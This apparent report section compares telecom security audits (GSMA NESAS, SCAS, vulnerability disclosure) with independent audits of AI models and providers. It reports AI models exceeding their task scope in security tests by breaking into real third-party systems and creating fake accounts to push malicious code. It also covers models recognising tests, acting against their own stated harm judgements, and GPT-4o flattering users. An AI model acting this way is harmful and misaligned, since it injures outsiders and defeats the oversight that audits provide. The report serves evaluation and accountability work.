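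Earlier cases did more harm. In four security tests built by an outside evaluation partner, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into third parties' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised a company's application. During part of that run, the model recognised that a cloud account was unrelated to the exercise and stopped. According to Axios, the incidents suggest that the models were still trying to complete their assigned test and had no goal of their own.

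Anthropic had trouble counting these incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. Auditors can avoid such a search by keeping complete network logs from the start.

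In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's security safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. In its reasoning, the model treated the project's maintainer as a simulated character.

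Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run with simulated tools and gradually added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task, even with 16 such additions. After they inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" into the model's summary of its earlier work, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

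Questions about what a model would do are quick to run and easy to grade, but here the answers were a poor guide to what the models did, so an auditor of a product with tools has to observe how it uses them.

Observing a model safely takes preparation that a SCAS laboratory rarely needs. Before the first run, the auditor should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, because the evaluation partner's instructions were wrong about whether this was possible. Someone with the power to stop the runs also needs to monitor them live and have a plan for contacting anyone affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger containment and monitoring, and practices for outside evaluators.

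However, a sealed environment needs simulated websites and tools, which may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Tests on the open internet are more realistic but can harm people outside the test. Better simulations can reduce this conflict, but GPT-6 Astra's 89% shows how hard it has become to build one that a leading model doesn't recognize as a test.

### How much of this also applies to 5G

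A telecom engineer could object that much of this is also true of network functions. A network function has an unlimited number of possible inputs, since a caller can keep varying the text in a JSON field and the order of requests. It can also behave differently from one run to the next, as the timing test of the AMF showed, and 3GPP's fuzzing clause allows for occasional chance failures.

Manufacturers have also built products that recognise tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. An AI provider could similarly send an auditor's account to a more cautious configuration. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that the company under audit can manipulate the evidence, and argue that auditors should test the evidence itself.

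The objection is right about certainty. A SCAS pass also covers only a small sample of possible faults, and free5GC's token fault remained in a widely used product until somebody sent a request that exposed it. Telecom testers could usefully report failure rates and confidence bounds for faults that depend on timing or load.

The comparison is less convincing once a test has found a problem. An engineer who corrects a faulty token check can expect it to refuse that whole class of bad tokens from then on. A developer who trains a model not to give a bad answer has to test the model again, because the training may not carry over to different wording or may change other behaviour.

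The comparison with Volkswagen is also limited. Engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test, so investigators could look for it and the company could remove it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the tendency changes from one version to the next. A model that cannot complete a task may also look for another company's server to use instead, which a UDM does not do.

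Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the emissions problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The equivalent for a model is to examine samples of real use, where there is no test to recognise. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that gradual releases and live monitoring should replace much of the current reliance on tests before release. The university could borrow or rent a car, but an auditor needs the provider's cooperation to see real conversations with a model, and has to protect the privacy of the customers who wrote them.

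## Choosing testers and keeping them independent

An auditor who needs a company's cooperation has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Telecom testers face the same pressure, because vendors generally choose and pay them. NESAS is meant to limit this pressure by dividing the work among several organisations and prescribing much of what testers must do and record.

### Who does what in NESAS

Version 3.0 of the NESAS documents, published in February 2025, separates the rules from the schemes that apply them. A group within GSMA maintains the rules, with members from operators, vendors, auditors and test laboratories. A scheme owner, which may be a public authority or GSMA itself, runs a scheme based on them. In its framework document, FS.13, GSMA divides the work like this:

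| Role | Task | Relationship with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Authorises auditors and laboratories, publishes lists of them and handles disputes | Receives its request for an audit |
| Auditing organisation | Examines how the vendor develops and maintains its products | Audits it; the scheme owner decides who picks the auditor |
| Test laboratory | Tests the product and checks that the vendor followed the audited process | Signs a contract with it directly |
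| Operator | Buys the product and decides whether its security is good enough | Can ask it for the reports |

GSMA assumes that the vendor pays for the NESAS audit. It presents a single audit as a saving for vendors, who would otherwise have to host and fund separate audits for operators and regulators.

The scheme owner must check that every auditor and laboratory is competent before authorising it. GSMA's *FS.14 v2.3 NESAS Security Test Laboratory Accreditation* (2023) set out the standard for accrediting laboratories. Accreditation means that an outside body has examined a laboratory and confirmed its competence, normally against the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025. Version 3.0 is more flexible and allows a scheme owner to authorise a laboratory through accreditation, assignment or "other suitable means", although the tests themselves must still comply with ISO/IEC 17025. An authorised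 laboratory may therefore not be accredited, so a buyer should ask whether it is.

Anyone may own a laboratory, but the laboratory and its individual evaluators have to be impartial and independent of the vendor whose product they test. A highly experienced leader must supervise the evaluators. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify and reduce risks to its impartiality, including financial ones, but does not prohibit it from being paid by the vendor.

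Under GSMA's *FS.15 v3.0* (2025), a vendor must make any employee within the scope of a NESAS audit available for interview if the auditor asks. AI auditors would want the same power. The NESAS visit normally lasts about four days, and the whole audit may take no more than three months. GSMA's audit guidelines, FS.46, call for both documents showing that the company has a control and proof that staff use it.

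### A market with two auditors

GSMA appoints the auditors for its own scheme by competitive tender, and vendors may choose among them. An undated GSMA web page lists only two auditors, atsec and NCC Group. NCC Group (2026) announced in June that GSMA had renewed the appointment it has held since 2022.

Both companies also work as testers. GSMA authorised NCC Group (2022) as a test laboratory, at the time the only one in the UK. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* page lists NESAS audits, SCAS tests, vendor training, and readiness assessments that estimate how much work a product needs to comply. One company can therefore hold more than one of the roles in the table, so a buyer should ask what else the auditor has sold to the vendor. These sources don't show that either company has advised, audited and tested the same vendor.

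With so few auditors, a vendor can't easily shop around for a lenient one. But an auditor that loses a large vendor may lose a substantial part of the market, which gives that vendor some influence even if it never threatens to leave.

### Testing on the vendor's premises

A laboratory may test a product at its own site, the vendor's or a third party's, and may do so remotely. GSMA's evaluation methodology, FS.47, allows remote tests particularly where shipping the product makes little sense or the laboratory could not easily recreate the test environment. Both sides agree on the location in writing, and the laboratory must confirm that it suits the tests.

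The vendor also supplies any tools needed to trigger the product's functions or capture evidence. Its staff may work closely with the evaluators, but the evaluators must run the tests themselves. When the evaluators work remotely, the laboratory and vendor must agree on how to prove that the product is the declared version. If the evaluators can't attend in person, they can ask for live video or interviews. They also choose a representative test to check that the remote arrangement works.

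These rules suit a model API quite well, since a frontier model will probably stay on the developer's servers. The auditor could choose the prompts, start the runs and receive the raw responses directly, while the developer's engineers kept the system working. If the engineers ran the tests and sent the auditor a spreadsheet of results, the audit would not meet the NESAS rule.

The vendor also has some influence over the scope, because it declares which network functions it wants evaluated and then agrees on the scope with the laboratory. But it cannot opt out of the general SCAS catalogue, and the report must list any functions left out. If a test case does not apply, the laboratory must explain why in writing.

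### What the public gets to see

At the end of a process audit, the auditor and vendor agree that the draft report reflects the auditor's findings, and both sign it. The scheme owner receives the full report. The public may see a summary only if the vendor has met every requirement and gives permission. A vendor's absence from a public list could therefore mean that it failed, refused publication or never applied.

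Product tests are even less visible. The laboratory gives its evaluation report to the vendor, which can share it with operators. The scheme owner gets a copy if it is going to list the product on its website. FS.47 requires the report to contain at least 21 items, but none is a record of earlier evaluations. A vendor could in principle receive a bad report, take the same product to another laboratory and show customers only the second result.

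Suppose each laboratory has a chance $q$ of missing a serious fault, and the laboratories' mistakes are independent. A vendor that tries $k$ of them gets at least one clean report with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 20\%$ and three laboratories, the probability is 49%. Testing takes time and money, so vendors may seldom do this. Still, a scheme owner could prevent it by registering every evaluation before it starts. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason.

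GSMA's *FS.13 v2.3 NESAS Overview* (2023) included a dispute resolution process, with possible scenarios and a list of matters outside its scope. Version 3.0 leaves the process to each scheme owner, but is inconsistent about whether they must define one. One clause uses "should", which in GSMA's terminology is only a recommendation, while another uses "shall". Before testing begins, a vendor needs to know which process will apply if it disagrees with the laboratory over an ambiguous result, such as Open5GS's early timeout.

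### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AI developers have no equivalent of a scheme owner, so they negotiate terms with each evaluator. The most detailed public example comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

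Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They were to answer seven agreed questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. This review had no required minimum scope, whereas a NESAS laboratory and vendor cannot remove the general catalogue from the scope they agree on.

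The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, but they could request data and question staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily have missed agents that took part in less obvious ways. After the investigators' draft reports described the gaps in this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over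 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A similar check would be useful in any audit where the company being audited selects the evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though it had agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the omitted excerpts and stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. NESAS's 21 required items do not include a comparable statement.

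METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but used about $400,000 in free API credits. It used them mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read transcripts too long for three people to get through. Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. In one case, Sol described an agent's submission of malicious code without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents.

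Telecom rules also permit vendors' tools, but a packet recorder isn't influenced by the traffic it records, as an AI model might be by the transcripts it reviews. An auditor who has to use the AI developer's model should have a random sample of its work rechecked by people or by another company's model. The developer would have to let the other company's model process confidential transcripts, perhaps on the developer's own servers.

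METR acknowledged that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stood by their conclusions. They took no fee, but they still cared how OpenAI would react because they needed companies to give them access.

A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. That comparison fits the Hugging Face incident better than NESAS does, because NESAS evaluates products whose vendors want a good result, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can choose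 not to apply.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR has had several arrangements with Anthropic, and they show how quickly the terms can change. In an early review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Two further rounds followed in the autumn:

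| Date and subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October: risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions |
| 5 November: risk from AI that speeds up AI research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

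The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

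Even with "no redactions", the public cannot check everything behind METR's judgement. The reviewers had read an internal version of the risk report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to the reviewers than the public evidence did.

This would be only the first part of an audit under NESAS. Jurkovic and colleagues called their work relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the company's own account. A NESAS auditor also starts with the vendor's documents, but must then check whether staff follow them.

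METR's November work went much further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

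That is a legitimate reason, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to every passage removed. The number of redactions also doesn't measure how open a company has been. Anthropic removed nothing from a review based on one document and a great deal from a review based on extensive internal data, but METR learned far more from the second. The commissioner should ask both what the evaluator saw and what the company removed.

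### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

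Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff access to internal tools and systems close to that of its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This improves on the terms of the October review, though METR's November assessment shows how much a company can still remove if it has a right to redact.

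The best argument for embedded evaluators is that outsiders can only request evidence they know about. At OpenAI, three people had to work out in a few days what data existed, how the company had selected it and what was missing. Someone who already knew the systems could have started with those answers. An embedded evaluator might also notice a problem before it became an incident, or see that staff had stopped following a written safety procedure.

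Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

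Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot end its supervision by cancelling a contract, so Amodei overstates the comparison. But the essay, written before the October arrangement, underestimates what an evaluator without that authority can do. METR has since published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including doubts about its monitoring and a possible missed warning threshold. These reports give customers and regulators information they would otherwise lack, even though METR cannot make Anthropic act on them.

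Outside auditors have the opposite strengths. Gu and colleagues tested prompt caches with ordinary accounts. They didn't need any provider's permission, no provider could edit their results, and other researchers could repeat the tests. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options, from a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access to a large group of more independent auditors with less. A large group can also cover more products and is harder for any one company to influence.

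Outside testers and embedded evaluators could make each other's work more reliable. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a provider has given their accounts a more cautious configuration than other customers get. An embedded evaluator could check this in the server logs without revealing the configuration. Outsiders could test claims that the embedded team had accepted from colleagues at the provider.

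### Government testers

Public institutes are not paid by the companies they test. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example. AISI can also obtain access that ordinary customers do not have, as it did when it tested Mythos 5 with the security safeguards switched off. Its staff can handle classified information that a private evaluator could not see.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security.

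Neither institute began with a legal right to demand a model, so both had to stay on reasonable terms with the developers. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may also be reluctant to embarrass them, and a security agency may prefer to keep a serious weakness secret. The Huawei centre's oversight board commissioned a yearly audit of the centre's independence, and a government AI institute could have one too.

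These institutes might be more useful as scheme owners than as the only testers. NIST's NVLAP programme already accredits laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. A public body could approve AI auditors, keep a register of audits and rule on disputes, while private organisations did most of the testing.

### NESAS rules that AI audits could use now

Competence criteria are easiest to adopt for the software that serves a model. A laboratory could seek accreditation for tests of API keys, tool permissions or model identity, because each has a defined procedure and a measurable error rate. Accreditation for behaviour tests would be easier to misread. It could show that a laboratory follows its method consistently, but buyers might think it proves that the method measures safety. Until better methods exist, whoever commissions the tests can at least require an experienced team leader, a second evaluator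 and a list of each person's financial and personal ties to the company.

Standardizing what reports contain requires only a clause in the contract, not a new institution. The most useful NESAS items are the tests the laboratory could not complete, its reasons for leaving out other tests, where it ran the tests, and every tool it used, with version and settings. An AI report should also include METR's redaction statement and an account of who selected the evidence.

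Another NESAS rule could make redactions easier to check. The auditor's report must include a cryptographic hash of every document reviewed. An AI auditor could publish the hashes of confidential files without publishing the files. A regulator or court that later obtained the files could then use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones the auditor had seen. NESAS auditors must also keep their records for at least ten years.

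Dispute resolution takes more work for AI audits, because a telecom process would mainly deal with test results, while AI companies also dispute what an evaluator may publish. The contract could name a third person, acceptable to both sides, to read the full text and decide whether each redaction protects a real secret. It should also set a deadline, after which the evaluator could publish everything not in dispute. The company could correct factual errors and add a reply.

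AI audits should not copy the NESAS requirement that the auditor and the vendor agree on the report and sign it. The two can realistically agree on a fairly narrow question, such as whether the vendor has a written procedure for handling vulnerabilities. An evaluator's opinion of catastrophic risk is much more open to argument, and a company that had to sign it could bargain over the wording.

Even with all these rules, testers would depend on the companies they judge. A NESAS laboratory relies on vendors for future contracts, and METR relies on developers for future invitations. A scheme owner can reduce the laboratory's dependence because FS.13 lets it decide which auditor a vendor gets and restrict the vendor's choice of laboratory. The scheme owner could assign testers in rotation and pay them from a levy on all vendors.

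METR already works without a fee, so a levy would not help it. Its weak point is that it depends on the company for access. The access agreement should therefore run for a fixed term, continue after an unfavourable report, and require the company to publish its reasons if it ends the agreement early.

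## Reporting faults, repairing them and testing again

A vendor can correct its own code if a tester finds that its UDM accepts expired tokens, but if every UDM accepts a dangerous token because 3GPP's rules allow it, the rules have to change. The telecom industry has separate routes for these reports. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (Compans and Zugenmaier, 2022) directs product faults to the vendor, flaws in a standard to the body that wrote it, and industry-wide weaknesses to GSMA's CVD programme.

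In practice, GSMA's programme also handles many flaws in standards. It does not take reports about one manufacturer's product, and GSMA's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) programme* warns researchers not to assume that a fault in open-source software affects every other implementation. Under this policy, free5GC's token fault should be reported to its developers, and the rule that treats an empty list of slices as permission for every slice should be reported to GSMA or 3GPP.

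Researchers do not always send reports to the right place. By October 2022, ETSI's disclosure programme had received 63 reports, of which 58 concerned ETSI's websites and other IT, three concerned 3GPP specifications, and only two concerned ETSI's own specifications.

### A report's path through GSMA

GSMA (2020) set out the process in detail. A newer version of the rules has existed since June 2024, so some details may have changed.

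1. The researcher describes the target, the weakness and how to exploit it, and agrees not to publish for a set period, normally 90 days.
2. GSMA aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and give an initial response within ten. Every report gets a CVD number, even if GSMA rejects it.
3. A panel of experts decides whether the report is in scope and considers possible repairs.
4. If a standard needs to change, GSMA sends a liaison statement, a formal letter, to the body responsible.
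5. GSMA may send its members a confidential briefing paper before the public learns of the weakness.
6. GSMA closes the case when it has sent out its advice.

A fault may remain unrepaired after GSMA closes the case, because GSMA cannot change another organisation's standard or install a patch in an operator's network. Compans and Zugenmaier report that the average time from receipt to closure fell from 93 days in 2017 to about 47 in the first eight months of 2022. This drop reflects well on GSMA's handling of reports, but the figures do not measure how long networks remained exposed.

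The experts work for GSMA's members, which include competing vendors and operators, but sit on the panel as individuals. By June 2025 the programme had considered more than 100 reports and formally acknowledged 53, according to GSMA (2025).

3GPP has responded to faults in several ways. Researchers found that 4G phones sent the network a list of their capabilities before encryption was in place, and 3GPP changed the specification so that security is set up first. In another case, some operators had configured their networks to accept phones without a required protection. 3GPP clarified that a network must reject such phones, but the operators still had to correct their settings. A third weakness let an attacker identify a subscriber from paging messages, which a network uses to alert a phone. 3GPP changed the 5G procedure, but in 2022 it was still investigating a repair for 4G.

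After 3GPP changes a rule, vendors have to change their products, and the SCAS may need a new test case. The proposed test for stolen tokens shows how far the test catalogue can lag behind the requirements.

### What NESAS requires of vendors

A vendor needs a working repair process before anyone reports a fault. GSMA (2025) tells NESAS auditors to check for:

- a security contact whom customers and outside researchers can reach securely;
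- monitoring of known vulnerabilities in third-party components;
- a process for getting patches to all affected operators with maintenance contracts;
- the ability to release a security patch without unrelated changes to the product;
- notices to those operators when a fix is available;
- an analysis of each flaw's root cause, with changes to prevent a repeat.

Keeping security patches separate lets an operator install an urgent repair without accepting new features. It also makes retesting easier, because less has changed. The root-cause analysis might lead to a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned.

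GSMA lets the vendor define its own timeframes rather than setting a deadline in days. The auditor examines a sample of cases to see whether the vendor follows them. A buyer that wants fixed deadlines can write them into its contract.

GSMA also identifies two ways a repair can fail. A vendor may patch a fault in one place and leave copies of it elsewhere, which was a real danger in free5GC. An operator may install an old version that brings back an old vulnerability.

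### When a telecom result expires

A NESAS evaluation report covers one release of a product and one version of the SCAS tests. GSMA says in FS.47 that an update to either "may trigger the need" for a new evaluation. A vendor could release a patch the day after a laboratory finished testing, and an operator could install software that no laboratory had tested. The operator can at least notice this, because NESAS requires every release to have a unique identifier that maps to a specific build.

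The laboratory must also document its test environment well enough for someone to rebuild it. If a product failed case E of the token test, the laboratory could recreate the set-up, install the patch and send an expired token again. It should then repeat the other token cases, because the patch may have broken another check.

GSMA's *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025) requires a full new audit of a vendor's processes after two years, after a change to the audited processes, or after a serious breach that might have affected them. If GSMA changes roughly fewer than five requirements, the vendor may be able to have an interim audit of those alone. This does not extend the two-year period.

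NESAS has no routine inspections between full audits, unlike certification under ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. Instead, each time a laboratory evaluates a product, it checks that the vendor followed the audited processes. A vendor that submits no new products could therefore go two years without an outside check.

### Bounties and legal protection for AI testers

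Many AI companies accept reports of ordinary software faults, and some pay bug bounties for them, but faults in a model's behaviour do not always qualify. When OpenAI opened its public bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, but only invited researchers could take part at first. A researcher should read a programme's scope before testing, because permission to look for a gateway fault may not cover attempts to make the model misbehave.

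Researchers who test without permission can lose their accounts or face legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules on disclosure. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension and give them an independent way to appeal.

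The proposal did not produce a general legal right to test. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that much of the difficulty came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This reasoning supports the technical half of the proposal. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its customers could adopt, but such protection still depends on each company's consent.

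Telecom researchers have no blanket legal protection either. GSMA's *How to submit your vulnerability and what to expect* (2022) tells them to obey the law, take no more data than they need and avoid disrupting services. GSMA cannot promise that an operator will not sue. In a commissioned audit, the contract should name the accounts and methods it authorises, and the provider should agree not to suspend those accounts for permitted tests.

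### One weakness in several developers' models

In 2025, researchers proposed a shared format for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. GSMA's 2020 form is a useful guide for such reports. It covers the product, the date of discovery, whether anyone is exploiting the weakness, which other organisations know about it, and whether the fault occurs "Always", "Often" or "Rarely". An AI report should give the frequency in numbers instead, such as 12 failures in 200 attempts, and add the model version, settings and full transcripts.

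The right recipient depends on where the weakness is:

| Location of the weakness | Telecom recipient | AI recipient |
|---|---|---|
| One company's product | Its vendor | Its provider |
| A shared software component | The component's developers and affected vendors | The developers of the engine or gateway, and affected providers |
| A rule or design common to many products | GSMA or the standards body | Every affected developer, preferably through a coordinator |

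The last row is where AI most lacks an established route. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that attack text developed on open-weight models also worked to some extent on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A report to OpenAI alone would not have protected Google's or Anthropic's customers. McDonald and Bar Or had to notify each provider of the leak they found in encrypted traffic, and some providers did not fix it.

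A coordinator could notify every affected developer on the same day and set one publication date. Otherwise, the first company to announce a repair might alert attackers to the weakness in everyone else's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could do this for its members. A public institute such as AISI would be better for weaknesses that reveal dangerous information and for reports about developers outside the forum. Either coordinator could adopt GSMA's rule that experts from competing companies serve as individuals.

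The coordinator would have fewer options than GSMA, because AI developers share no specification that they could all correct. Each would have to repair its own model and test the result. Faults in open-weight models would be even harder to fix, because a developer can publish a better version but cannot make people delete the copies they have already downloaded.

### Why repairing a model is different

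A programmer could correct the faulty comparison in free5GC's token check, and a tester could confirm the repair by sending the same bad token again. The change might still introduce another fault, as one free5GC patch did, but an engineer can read the changed lines and work out which functions use them.

A developer can try to correct a model's bad answer by retraining the model, changing its system prompt or adding a filter. Retraining adjusts many of the weights, and the model uses the same weights to answer questions on unrelated subjects. A new system prompt affects every conversation that includes it. A filter does not change the model but may block harmless requests. The auditor therefore needs to retest with the failed prompt, new wordings of it, similar requests that the model should answer, and ordinary tasks unrelated to the fault.

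Even a retest with the original prompt needs many runs, and rarer faults need more, just as they do when the auditor is first looking for them. To keep an ineffective repair's chance of passing below 5%, the auditor needs 29 runs if the fault appeared in 10% of runs before the repair, and 299 if it appeared in 1%.

Side effects can require larger samples. Suppose the old version passed a fraction $p_1$ of ordinary tasks and the new one passes $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test, each version needs about

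$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. For a fall from 90% to 87%, that is about 1,770 answers per version. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number. An auditor who tried 50 tasks before and after a repair could easily miss a change of the size that one system-prompt instruction caused in Claude Code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

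A company can test a change extensively and still miss its main effect, as OpenAI did with an update it later withdrew to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive. Instead, the model began to praise almost any idea.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the ChatGPT update to 25 April and the start of its withdrawal to 28 April. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which could harm someone in a mental-health crisis. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

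The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its checks before release fell into four groups:

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat quality and general usefulness | None measured sycophancy |
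| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly serious harms from malicious use or dangerous advice | Excessive agreement was not among the blocking risks |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the model |

The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then looked for signs that users approved. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in both the training and the trial.

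OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. As with the owner of an access token in SCAS, the requirement existed but no test checked it. Comparing the Model Spec line by line with the release tests could have revealed the gap before the update reached any user.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, then restored the earlier model, which took about a day. Restoring old weights is the closest a model developer can get to undoing a code change, because the developer already knows much about how the old model behaves. It also brings back any faults the update had corrected.

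Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, did report sycophancy measurements. Most of the other promises concern internal decisions that outsiders cannot check without access to release records.

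The case also shows why a model needs exact version names. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch a year earlier, yet users still saw the same name. Under the NESAS rule, each update would have had its own identifier, and an auditor could have said which version a result applied to.

### Which changes should trigger a new test

A full audit after every change would be impractical, but each kind of change calls for some tests:

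| Change | Tests to repeat | Case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All behaviour tests, including unrelated tasks | The GPT-4o update |
| System prompt or default settings | Behaviour tests on the finished product | Claude Code's quality problems |
| Filter or its threshold | Harmful requests and similar harmless ones | Any filter can trade missed harm for false alarms |
| Tools or their permissions | Permission tests and observed runs with the tools | Claude's unintended actions on real websites |
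| Inference engine, hardware or compression | Model identity, known-answer and overlapping-request tests, and a vulnerability scan | Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 |
| Gateway or key checks | Key and permission tests on every route | The LiteLLM and Triton faults |

If several parts change together, the auditor should test the combination as well as the parts, because each of OpenAI's changes had looked harmless on its own. A newly published attack or vulnerability should also trigger a test, even if the provider has changed nothing.

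Developers' own rules for retesting are narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, which it has since revised, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Both documents concern severe risks, and neither would clearly have required a new test after a change that made a model more flattering or moved it to a different inference engine.

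Models also change faster than these rules may suggest. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026 and had published results for Mythos 5.2 by 2 December, with Mythos 5.1 in between. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders, but Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did. A buyer who applied the first result to Mythos 5.1 would have been badly misinformed, despite the small change in version number. An audit that took three months, the limit for a NESAS process audit, could be out of date soon after publication.

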